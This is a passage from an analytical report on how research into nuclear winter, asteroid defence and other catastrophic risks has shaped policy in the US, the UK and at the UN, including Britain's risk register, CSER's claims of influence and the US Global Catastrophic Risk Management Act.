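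Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had already reached similar results. In August 1983 they studied a war with about 6,300 warheads and 5,300 megatons. They estimated that smoke could block at least 90% of the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere and cool continental areas by up to 30°C. They listed many doubtful assumptions but considered their results in "qualitative accord" with those of the TTAPS group. The study became public decades later. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reprints an account of it by the National Security Archive, a private group that obtains government records. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, looked for ways to weaken the nuclear winter hypothesis but conceded that nobody had ruled it out.

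### Washington and Moscow

Congress held hearings and ordered the Pentagon to report on nuclear winter by March 1985. Lawmakers wanted it to review the science, evaluate what the science meant for nuclear weapons, arms control and civil defence, and explain how it would use the results in its policies. Weinberger accepted that smoke and dust could cool the Earth in roughly the way TTAPS described, but argued that nobody could predict by how much.

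Several of the technical criticisms were reasonable. The TTAPS model was one-dimensional, so it represented changes with height but not differences between places. It left out the oceans, which hold a great deal of heat and would moderate the cooling. It also spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere at the start, so temperatures fell too quickly. In research for the Pentagon, R. D. Small and B. W. Bush had examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities and found that wildfires there would produce less smoke than TTAPS assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. But the TTAPS results depended heavily on smoke from burning cities, which their study did not cover.

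In the policy section, Weinberger proposed no changes. He concluded that deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, all remained sound. He argued that each of these existing programmes would also reduce the danger to the climate because, for example, more accurate missiles would need smaller warheads and a missile shield would destroy some warheads in flight. He thought the science was not yet mature enough to justify new measures aimed at the climate itself. This is close to a symbolic use of research, since the administration cited the finding to support policies it had already chosen.

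The government did pay for more research. The Pentagon's budget for the subject rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986, and the Department of Energy spent about $2 million a year.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev both spoke about nuclear winter. Reagan called it "theoretically possible", according to a document released by the National Security Archive. In a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, he compared it with a volcanic eruption that had caused snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear war would do. Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. In 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, and a treaty on long-range weapons followed in 1991.

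These remarks show that the research reached both leaders, but they are weak evidence that it caused the treaties. Before TTAPS, Reagan had already proposed eliminating the intermediate-range missiles, in 1981, and cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000, in 1982. Gorbachev was speaking more than a decade after the events and had other reasons to disarm, including the cost of the arms race and the Chernobyl accident. In a paper reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, American intelligence officers admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. A Soviet planning document that cited the climate models and changed a negotiating position would be much better evidence.

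### The scientific dispute and the loss of interest

The size of the effect depends on many uncertain quantities. A simplified calculation multiplies the area that burns by the fuel in each square kilometre, the share of the fuel that burns, the soot produced per tonne of fuel burned, and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each of these five numbers could be half or twice the best estimate, and all the errors went the same way, the soot estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 32. Scientists who agree on the physics of soot and sunlight can therefore still disagree about whether a particular war would cause a famine.

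In December 1984 the National Academy's committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone. Better models in the later 1980s predicted less extreme cooling, and some researchers began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) thinks the large international studies of the period still supported the main conclusion that a superpower war would have catastrophic effects on the climate.

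Research almost stopped when the Cold War ended, then revived in 2007 when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that about 100 small warheads could cool the world enough to damage harvests. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated a similar war and found almost no effect on the climate, because little soot reached the stratosphere. Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated fire had too little fuel.

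Ross, a historian, thinks scientists' employers help explain the disagreement. University researchers have generally predicted severe effects, while scientists at weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear arms, have emphasised the uncertainties. The laboratories' financial interest is a reason to examine their assumptions closely, but it does not show those assumptions are wrong. The 1983 Livermore study also does not fit the pattern well, because scientists at a weapons laboratory broadly agreed with Sagan's group.

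In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) reviewed the literature to find out why the American government had lost interest in the subject. They work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which also built DART. They attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy solutions, the mixing of science with politics, and uncertainties that researchers struggled to resolve. They did not look for classified studies, so they can describe only the government's public interest. Private money has partly filled the gap, and Scouras and colleagues credit a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy with many recent papers on the effects of nuclear war on oceans, food and the economy.

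### The National Academies study

Congress returned to the subject when it ordered a new independent study in the defence authorisation law for 2021. The National Academies published the study, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, paid for it. The committee first used classified information to examine how the government models fires and smoke, then reviewed the open science. Its task did not include radioactive fallout.

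The committee proposed four scenarios for future models: 2,000 warheads in a war between major powers, 400 in a smaller strategic exchange, 150 between regional powers, and a single explosion. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist, and some had assumed that countries would use every warhead they had. The committee thought they would more likely use about half. It found the greatest uncertainty in how modern cities would burn and in how people and economies would respond.

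The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how any of its four war scenarios would affect the climate. Its main recommendation was that American agencies organise comparisons in which several research groups run the same scenarios through different models. Climate scientists already do this for global warming, and it shows how much of a disagreement comes from the models and how much from the assumptions used in them. But the committee did not rank its many recommendations, so agencies have little guidance on what to fund first.

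Some witnesses worried about how such a study might affect deterrence. In *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*, Diaz-Maurin (2024) reports that one witness, Christopher Yeaw, warned against giving Russia and China the impression that the United States was "self-deterred" by environmental concerns. Yeaw works at a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Robock took the warning to mean that the nuclear establishment has an interest in playing down the effects. Yeaw was not speaking for the government, but the remark shows how even a correct finding about the climate can become a military problem.

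### The UN panel

The General Assembly's last study of the subject came out in 1988. According to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a scientific advisory group recommended a new study in 2023, and Ireland and New Zealand then sponsored a resolution. Zia Mian, a Princeton physicist, was among its most active supporters. This is stronger evidence of scientists' influence than the 1980s treaties, because the scientists asked for a particular study and governments then created it.

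A committee of the UN General Assembly approved the proposal in 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). France, Russia and Britain voted against it both times. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour. The United States abstained in committee and cast no vote in December.

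A British spokesperson said of the consequences of nuclear war, "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that", and added that the resolution would not advance disarmament. Diaz-Maurin also quotes Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear doctrine, who thought that China voted in favour to look more responsible than its rivals and that the vote might relieve pressure on it to explain its growing arsenal. A vote for the study therefore does not show that a government intends to act on it.

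The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts to the panel in 2025. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), their mandate covers climate, radiation, health, agriculture, ecosystems and the world economy over "days, weeks and decades". This is broader than the American study, which left out fallout. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, Cetto (2025), the panel's chair, told member states that the members had first met in September 2025 and divided into three groups, which deal with the physical effects, the direct harm to people and ecosystems, and the wider economic and social consequences. The panel can commission studies as well as review them, and its report is due in 2027.

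The panel spent much of 2026 gathering evidence. In April, Cetto and another member spoke at Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026), held during a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York two days later, where speakers asked for regular contact with outside experts. Researchers on catastrophic risk have also contributed directly. Existential Crunch's blog post *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* began as an invited contribution to the panel, with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that studies food supply after global catastrophes. In November 2026 Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) still described the panel's assessment as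 under way, and the panel had published no findings.

### Why the outcomes differed

Asteroid research reached all five levels of uptake. Nuclear winter research received more publicity and was the subject of several official assessments, but it is hard to find a practice that any government changed because of it.

| Level of uptake | Asteroids | Nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Requests from Congress from 1990; worldwide alert in 2025 | Hearings in the 1980s; remarks by Reagan and Gorbachev |
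| Assessment | *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992); continuous tracking | Pentagon report (1985); UN study (1988); National Academies study (2025); UN panel due to report in 2027 |
| Commitment | 90% goals of 1998 and 2005 | Research plans only |
| Resources | $4 million in 2009; about $250 million requested for 2024 | About $4.5 million planned for 1986; little public money after the Cold War |
| Changed practice | Routine surveys, agreed warning rules, DART | None clearly due to the research |

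Two cases cannot fully separate the possible explanations, because asteroid research had nearly every advantage at once. Comparisons within each case help, however. NASA's two asteroid goals relied on the same science, had measurable targets and faced no serious opponent. NASA met the cheaper goal a few years late and missed the more expensive one, so cost affects how far an agency will go. But cost does not explain the neglect of nuclear winter research. The American government planned to spend more on it in 1986 than NASA spent looking for asteroids in 2009, even before adjusting for inflation.

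Having an agency with a budget was also not enough. The Pentagon had plenty of money and some interest in the science, but Congress had asked it to judge whether its own weapons policy was wrong. NASA could respond to the asteroid warnings by building telescopes and spacecraft, which it wanted to do anyway, and could report its progress as a percentage. Nuclear winter has no comparable target because, although officials can count warheads, scientists can't tell them how many would be safe.

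Scientific disagreement gave officials a good reason to wait, but agreement might not have changed their policy. Weinberger wrote that officials had considered other global effects of nuclear war before and had each time concluded that deterrence would remain sound even if the effects were very severe. The British government fully accepted that nuclear war would be devastating and voted against the panel anyway. A strategic interest in nuclear weapons therefore seems to have been a larger obstacle than scientific disagreement. Planetary defence did not threaten that interest and had the support of some weapons scientists. Teller, who had tried to refute nuclear winter, argued in the 1990s for using nuclear explosives against asteroids.

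Strategic interest explains much less about how governments prepare for food shortages. A country without nuclear weapons could plan for several years of poor harvests without weakening anyone's deterrent, and Scouras and colleagues list limited preparations like these among the options for the United States. New Zealand sponsored the UN resolution, and most of its citizens want plans for nuclear war, but Kerr and colleagues found the country's own preparations limited. The more ordinary obstacles that officials described to Nathan and Hyams, such as short budgets and the lack of a single responsible ministry, probably matter more there.

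## Catastrophic risk in Britain's national risk planning

Every few years the British government ranks the emergencies that could strike the country and publishes most of the list as the National Risk Register. Britain has some of the best-known researchers on existential risk, so it is a good place to check whether their work changes what a government plans for.

Existential risk researchers had an early chance to inform the British government in 2014, when Mark Walport, then its chief scientific adviser, devoted his annual report to innovation and risk. A companion volume of evidence included a chapter on threats to human survival, Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014). They argued that new technologies probably threaten humanity's survival more than nature does. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1-in-500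 chance of causing extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 1.8% (0.998^2000), so the true risk is probably lower. Humanity has no similarly long record with engineered viruses or advanced AI from which to infer that their risk is low.

Beckstead and Ord's evidence on AI was thin. In a 2012 survey, 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and the median respondent gave an 8% chance that AI able to do most human jobs would be "extremely bad" for humanity. In 2009, a panel of about 20 leading researchers had dismissed such outcomes as unlikely. Beckstead and Ord thought this disagreement justified more research, and wanted the government to include long-term AI risks in its horizon scanning, the routine search for future threats.

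The 2014 chapter gained attention but went no further, and the volume carried a notice that its contents did not represent government policy. In September 2021, the government's National AI Strategy committed officials to assessing the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities and goals that conflict with people's. Maas, Cooke and colleagues welcomed this commitment on behalf of CSER in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021). The chapter probably deserves little of the credit, because by then AI had advanced a long way and researchers had spent years making the case in other ways.

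### How the national risk assessment works

The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, which the government keeps secret. One department takes responsibility for each risk, and officials score all the risks in the same way. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describe the steps:

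1. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of an event once they have set aside highly unlikely ones.
2. They estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For terrorism and other malicious acts they use two years, because such threats change faster.
3. They score the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine these into one impact score.
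4. They place the risk on a grid with five bands for likelihood (below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%) and five for impact, from minor to catastrophic.

Panels of experts from universities, industry and charities also challenge the assessments. The 2026 register, published on 14 July, covers 95 risks and scenarios. Officials rated the impact of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%, assuming that up to half the population would fall ill. They gave the same ratings to a failure of the water system that cuts off drinking water.

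This process can exclude extreme risks in its first two steps. The first removes the most extreme versions of an event before anyone scores them, and the second excludes dangers that will take more than five years to develop. The top impact band also has no upper limit, so it does not distinguish among the largest risks that remain. In the 2023 register, that band began at 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. The 2026 register seems to use a similar scale, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives 200 deaths as the upper limit for a "moderate" impact, two bands below the top.

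Suppose two events each have a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, but one would kill 1,001 people and the other 80 million. Over five years each has a chance of about 0.05%, so both belong in the same cell of the risk matrix, with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact. But expected deaths per year are about 0.1 for the first event and 8,000 for the second.

Most of those 80 million deaths would be abroad, and officials score mainly the harm to Britain. But if Britain's share of the deaths matched its share of world population, about 0.8%, some 650,000 people in Britain would die. That is 65 expected deaths a year, still about 650 times as many as from the smaller event.

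The focus on domestic harm may also explain why the 2026 grid puts what the Cabinet Office calls "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK" in the same cell as heatwaves and river flooding. In this scenario, one state launches a nuclear strike because it has misread another's intentions. That position might suit a small nuclear exchange abroad, but not a war that caused a nuclear winter, because Britain's harvests could fail too. The public grid is also incomplete. The Cabinet Office withholds the position of a conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories, and its entry on that risk mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack. Officials may therefore take the worst cases more seriously than the register suggests.

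Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson criticised national risk assessments on similar grounds in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2023. They used a demonstration set of risks to show that rankings depend on choices governments seldom justify in public, such as the time horizon, the discount rate, the scenario and the rule for setting priorities. They also found that these assessments omit almost all of the largest risks. Global catastrophes still looked important when Boyd and Wilson counted only harm to people already alive and discounted future harm heavily. They wanted governments to discuss the assumptions with experts and the public before ranking the risks.

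British planners keep the grid partly because its logarithmic scales, on which each likelihood band is about five times the one below, let them show very different risks on one page. They choose a representative range of risks, rather than listing every danger, so that they can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts or large numbers of sick people. They set aside remote possibilities to keep the preparations proportionate. Officials also rate their confidence in each score.

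This is a good defence of the grid as a tool for local emergency services, which can do little about human extinction but need to know how many hospital beds a flood might fill. It is less convincing when ministers use the assessment to set national priorities. The government tests its preparedness against the reasonable worst-case scenarios, so the country can be ready for those and still be unprepared for anything worse.

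### The proposals of 2021

COVID-19 gave researchers a better opportunity to influence policy than they had in 2014. In March 2021 the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, which promised a national resilience strategy covering "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, responded in June with a plan for ministers. The centre, an intermediary organisation, was run by two people who had worked in the Cabinet Office and the overseas aid department.

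*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) recommended actions for the next 12 months and priced many of them, in time for the government's spending review. The recommendations with an annual price add up to about £53 million, including £35 million for computing power for AI safety and other socially useful research. Ord and colleagues compared such sums with the cost of COVID-19 to Britain, which they put at more than £300 billion in 2020 alone.

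They thought Britain identified risks fairly well but tended to leave out unlikely and future ones. The latest register had put deaths from a new infectious disease other than influenza at up to 100. The government had planned for an influenza pandemic, but even that plan did not include a lockdown. They also found that nobody in central government had the job of checking whether departments' plans were any good.

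They proposed adopting the "three lines of defence", a common arrangement in large companies. Small units inside departments would manage particular extreme risks. A central office under a Chief Risk Officer would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. An independent institute, answerable to Parliament, would audit the whole system. They estimated the cost at £8.3 million a year.

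CSER submitted its own evidence on the resilience strategy that September. In it, Maas and colleagues praised the government for treating catastrophic and existential risks as a separate category, and asked it to name them in the strategy's opening vision. They also wanted officials to study how smaller hazards combine, to consult citizens' assemblies, and to accept that Britain cannot protect itself from global risks on its own. A ministry could agree with most of these requests without changing anything, but it would have to either accept or reject a request for a Chief Risk Officer.

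A House of Lords committee also began an inquiry into risk planning in October 2020 and published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. According to PreventionWeb's summary, *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee thought the government should put less effort into forecasting separate risks and more into general resilience, so that the whole of society could respond to whatever happened. It also called for a government chief risk officer. General resilience is useful against a catastrophe nobody has predicted, but it also gives officials a reason not to study the extreme cases separately. The institute that Ord and colleagues had proposed was meant to do that separate study.

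The government replied to the committee in 2022 and set out its own plans that December in the Resilience Framework. It created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office but kept a lead department responsible for each risk.

### What the government adopted

The table follows five of the recommendations in *Future Proof* to the middle of 2026. The last row combines two of them.

| Recommendation and estimated cost | What the government promised | What it funded or did |
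|---|---|---|
| One body responsible for all biological threats (£1 million a year) | A lead minister and a Cabinet Office task force (2023) | Departments still share responsibility; large sums for laboratories and vaccines |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council and liaison officer (£1 million a year) | A Biological Security Leadership Council (2023) | Reported convening "senior governance and advisory forums" |
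| A prize for software that interprets metagenomic data (£3 million once) | Better detection technology (2023) | Metagenomic surveillance, with no prize reported |
| A Chief Risk Officer and independent institute (£8.3 million a year), and a red team (£800,000 a year) | A Head of Resilience (2022); independent panels (after July 2025) | A red team for one assessment; a pilot of the panels |

The government did most on biosecurity. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy promised a Biological Security Leadership Council where officials would meet the life sciences and biotechnology industries. *Future Proof* had proposed a body with nearly the same name. The similarity may reflect the report's influence, but officials could instead have borrowed the name from the Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, an existing body that Ord and colleagues had suggested as a model.

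The strategy also made a lead minister responsible for reporting to Parliament every year, according to Pathology in Practice's *Government updates plans against biological threats*. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, questioned whether this would break down the barriers between departments. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led four of the strategy's 15 intended outcomes, and eight other government bodies led or shared the rest. Britain therefore has better coordination than before, but not the single body that Ord and colleagues wanted.

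Biosecurity received much more money than had been requested. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience reported that £1.5 billion a year would support the government's 2023 biosecurity strategy, but that total does not show how much of the spending was new. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report, lists about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres at Weybridge, Porton Down and Harwell. Fourteen departments and agencies now use a "Biothreats Radar" that combines data on outbreaks, and officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The government also ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

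Metagenomics is the clearest case of the government sharing an aim but choosing its own method. A laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known pathogens, so doctors can find a virus they were not looking for. Ord and colleagues thought this might have changed the course of COVID-19 if it had been widely available at the start of 2020. The government has now tried it on patients' samples and wastewater, and piloted it for public health analysis over a winter.

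In biosecurity, therefore, the government committed resources and changed its practice. Its preparations cover engineered pandemics as well as natural ones. However, the term "existential" has lost some of its meaning. In the foreword to the progress report, a minister wrote that COVID-19 had shown biological risks to be "an existential threat to our way of life", although the pandemic came nowhere near an existential catastrophe by the usual definitions.

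The government's general approach to managing extreme risks changed less. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), which reports on the first year of a plan published in July 2025, confirms that lead departments are still responsible for the risks. However, the government set up its first dedicated red team, a group that looks for faults in official plans. It examined 23 emergency capabilities for the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment. In December 2025, the Cabinet Office also piloted panels of outside experts that will scrutinise preparations for the largest crises. These panels do part of the work of the proposed institute, but the Cabinet Office convenes them, so they are less independent than a body answerable to Parliament.

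The government is also reviewing the risk assessment and plans to make changes from 2027. It is considering using several scenarios for each risk. Officials could then score an ordinary pandemic and a far worse one separately, although both would still be in the top impact band unless the scale was also extended. Ord and colleagues had asked the government to assess vulnerability, meaning how well existing safeguards would work. The Cabinet Office has since built a "Risk Vulnerability Tool", but this estimates how many people would suffer disproportionately in an emergency. The red team's work is closer to what Ord and colleagues requested.

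AI is mostly outside the government's risk grid. The government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that, like climate change, gradually weakens the country, and covered it in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. Departments must show how chronic risks could worsen the emergencies they plan for. AI could make cyber attacks faster, for example. This approach suits the gradual effects of AI better than a sudden loss of control over it. Much of the government's technical work on loss of control takes place at the AI Security Institute.

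*Future Proof* may have contributed to these changes, but others were asking for the same things. A parliamentary committee had recommended a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, six months before *Future Proof* appeared, and the government had already promised to review its biological security strategy. In July 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 recommended using red teams and ending reliance on single worst-case scenarios. The government's red team followed two years later, five years after *Future Proof*, and the Cabinet Office credits the inquiry with improvements to its crisis response. COVID-19 and the inquiry are therefore the more likely causes, though researchers may have influenced the details.

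### CSER's account of its own influence

CSER's claims about its own influence appear in *Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted under philosophy for the 2021 assessment of British research. Effects outside universities counted for a quarter of the grade, and the grades affect how much public money universities receive.

The best-supported claim concerns the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. A paper by Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, and two co-authors recommended such a group, and they launched it in January 2018. The group's coordinator testified that it "would not exist" without CSER's research. Crediting research with an outcome requires this kind of statement, and there is little reason to doubt it, because CSER's researchers helped to create the group and the centre hosted its secretariat for the first year. But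 their involvement also makes the statement weak evidence that anyone in government used the research. All-party groups are informal groups of members of both houses and have no official power.

Lord Bird, who led the campaign for a Future Generations Bill, confirmed that neither the campaign nor the draft bill would have existed without CSER. His account is stronger evidence than the coordinator's because he is a legislator, though he also co-chaired the group. The bill has not become law.

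Other claims have less evidence. The university reports "a significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, but the only support it lists is a copy of the advice that CSER sent. This shows that the Commission received the advice but doesn't show that the advice changed anything. The university's evidence for two policy conferences is web pages about the events. It also claims that CSER inspired the Finnish government's report on existential risk, but cites a professor at Tampere University rather than the official who ordered the report. Its evidence for a change in how AI researchers publish comes from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition that worked with CSER on the subject, rather than from OpenAI, the company whose behaviour is supposed to have changed.

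Some of the supporters appear in several of these sources. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, testified for the case study as vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. In June 2021 he endorsed *Future Proof*, which listed him as a visiting researcher at CSER. He and Lord Rees, one of CSER's founders, were both members of the Lords committee. This is not improper, and close relationships with politicians are one way research reaches government. But a testimonial, an endorsement and a parliamentary report are not three independent signs of influence if the same few people are behind them.

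The claims may still be true. But the university had about 750 words to describe its impact and an incentive to choose its successes, so readers cannot tell how many submissions and meetings had no effect. It also chose the witnesses, and evidence from people with no stake in the grade would be more convincing. For the European white paper, a researcher could compare the Commission's drafts from before and after CSER's advice arrived, and ask the officials who wrote them why they made the changes.

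## The United States Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers the extreme cases that British planners tend to set aside. The act puts the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" into federal law and requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess both kinds of risk.

### Definitions and duties

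The U.S. Code defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Congress left out Bostrom's idea of lost potential, so officials can apply the definition without deciding what humanity ought to become. The Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act sets no threshold for deaths or economic losses, so it is unclear whether COVID-19 would count.

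Congress listed six examples of threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani find the criteria for this list unclear. For instance, it omits solar storms, although the sponsors' press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs), mentions solar flares as a danger the government was not ready for.

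The Act assigns most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the department's disaster response agency.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess global catastrophic and existential risk and report to four congressional committees | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add a strategy for protecting the population to each of the plans that coordinate federal agencies in a disaster | None |
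| Test the strategy in a national exercise | One year after adding the strategy |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise |
| Recommend further preparations and legal powers to Congress | None |

Only the assessment has a fixed deadline. The exercise and the report are due only if FEMA adds the strategy. If FEMA added it in March 2027, for example, it would have to hold the exercise by March 2028, and the report would follow within another year.

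The strategy must cover food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation, health services and public safety. The U.S. Code also requires planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces can give little help. British officials, by contrast, remove the most extreme versions of an event before scoring it. The American approach helps with unfamiliar threats, because a plan for distributing water without electricity is useful whatever caused the power failure.

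The Act defines a "catastrophic incident" broadly enough to include a very bad national disaster. It lists transport, communications, energy, health and water as sectors that could be harmed, but not agriculture, although failed harvests are the main way a nuclear winter or a supervolcano would kill people far from the event. Planners could add agriculture, but a plan for a few months of disruption would also satisfy the Act's wording.

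### Passage through Congress

Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the bill in the Senate in June 2022. They were the senior members of their parties on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which approved the bill by voice vote on 3 August. An identical bill had reached the House of Representatives a few days earlier, according to LegiScan's *US SB4488* (2022). In October the sponsors tried to add the text to the annual defence authorisation bill through an amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2022). The text became law as part of the defence act on 23 December.

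Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so attaching a small bill to it is a reliable way to get the bill through. The final vote is therefore poor evidence of what members thought about catastrophic risk, because many who voted for the defence act may not have known that it included the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

The bill became weaker between June and December. The original version, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), gave the main duties to the President, supported by a new interagency committee that a presidential representative would co-chair. It set a one-year deadline for the strategy and required a report, including a budget proposal, on whether the government could keep working through a global catastrophe. The final law contains none of this. It covers how to supply the population but no longer requires a review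 of how the country would be governed. The August version would also have made the strategy public, which the final law does not do.

The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate with 16 sets of officials, including the leaders of the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, which manage America's nuclear weapons. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and help prepare the assessments and reports. If the Pentagon declined to discuss how a nuclear war might start, the Secretary could not use the Act to compel it.

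There is limited evidence that researchers influenced the bill. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), cites a 2021 survey of risks by the Global Challenges Foundation and *Global Trends 2040*, a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies. Both citations are in a short section on why the country needed the law. The only drafting help the report mentions came from federal agencies.

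Portman gave a different reason for the bill, saying that COVID-19 had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared". The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, but only after the senators had introduced it. Researchers clearly supplied the vocabulary, since Congress is unlikely to have arrived at "existential risk" and this list of hazards without them. It is much less clear whether any group proposed the law or persuaded its sponsors. An advocate's draft from before June 2022 with matching clauses would be good evidence that one did.

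### The RAND assessment

The department and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, the American policy research organisation, runs for the department. The centre produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). RAND announced the report in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024. This was ten months after the legal deadline, although the department may have sent the report to Congress sooner. The report carries a notice that its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion.

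Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified literature on the Act's six threats and treated AI as the main emerging technology. They searched one large database and found 251 relevant articles on extreme climate change, 178 on asteroids, 114 on nuclear war, 108 on pandemics, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes. For each hazard, they examined how a catastrophe could happen, what it would do, how good the evidence was, and what could reduce the danger. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event could kill relatively few people and still bring organised society to a halt.

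| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change in risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | None |
| Asteroid or comet | A 3-kilometre object about every 10 million years; a 300-metre object about every 100,000 | None, or a decrease |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Increase |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% | Increase |
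| Pandemic | No figure | Increase |
| AI | No figure | Increase, of unknown size |

Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was strong enough to call a catastrophe very unlikely for only the first two hazards. They concluded that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of a global catastrophe from the other four. The climate figure is the probability of a given level of warming. How that warming would affect civilisation is a separate and harder question.

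The first item the U.S. Code requires in the report is a set of expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, but Willis and colleagues did not focus on probabilities. They explain that evidence is scarce for new or very rare risks, and that they doubted structured expert surveys could make up for the shortage. They also thought that comparing figures based on such different kinds of evidence would hide more than it revealed.

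Estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely. If the chance of nuclear war this century were 80% and the risk were constant, the chance within 30 years would be about 38% (1 − 0.2^0.3). Under one of the lowest estimates, it would be close to zero. A combined figure for all six hazards would therefore depend mostly on which nuclear estimate the analysts chose.

Leaving out such a figure was honest, but Shulman and Thornley's case for spending relies on probabilities, and a budget office can do little with the finding that a risk is deeply uncertain and probably growing. Willis and colleagues do put the chance of a supereruption over 30 years at about 0.2% and the chance of an impact by a 3-kilometre asteroid at about 0.0003%, which makes the eruption more than 600 times as likely. Yet NASA tracks asteroids, while Willis and colleagues found no organised international effort to monitor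 supervolcanoes. The global effects of a supereruption are less certain and nobody has a credible way to prevent one, but governments could still monitor supervolcanoes and store food.

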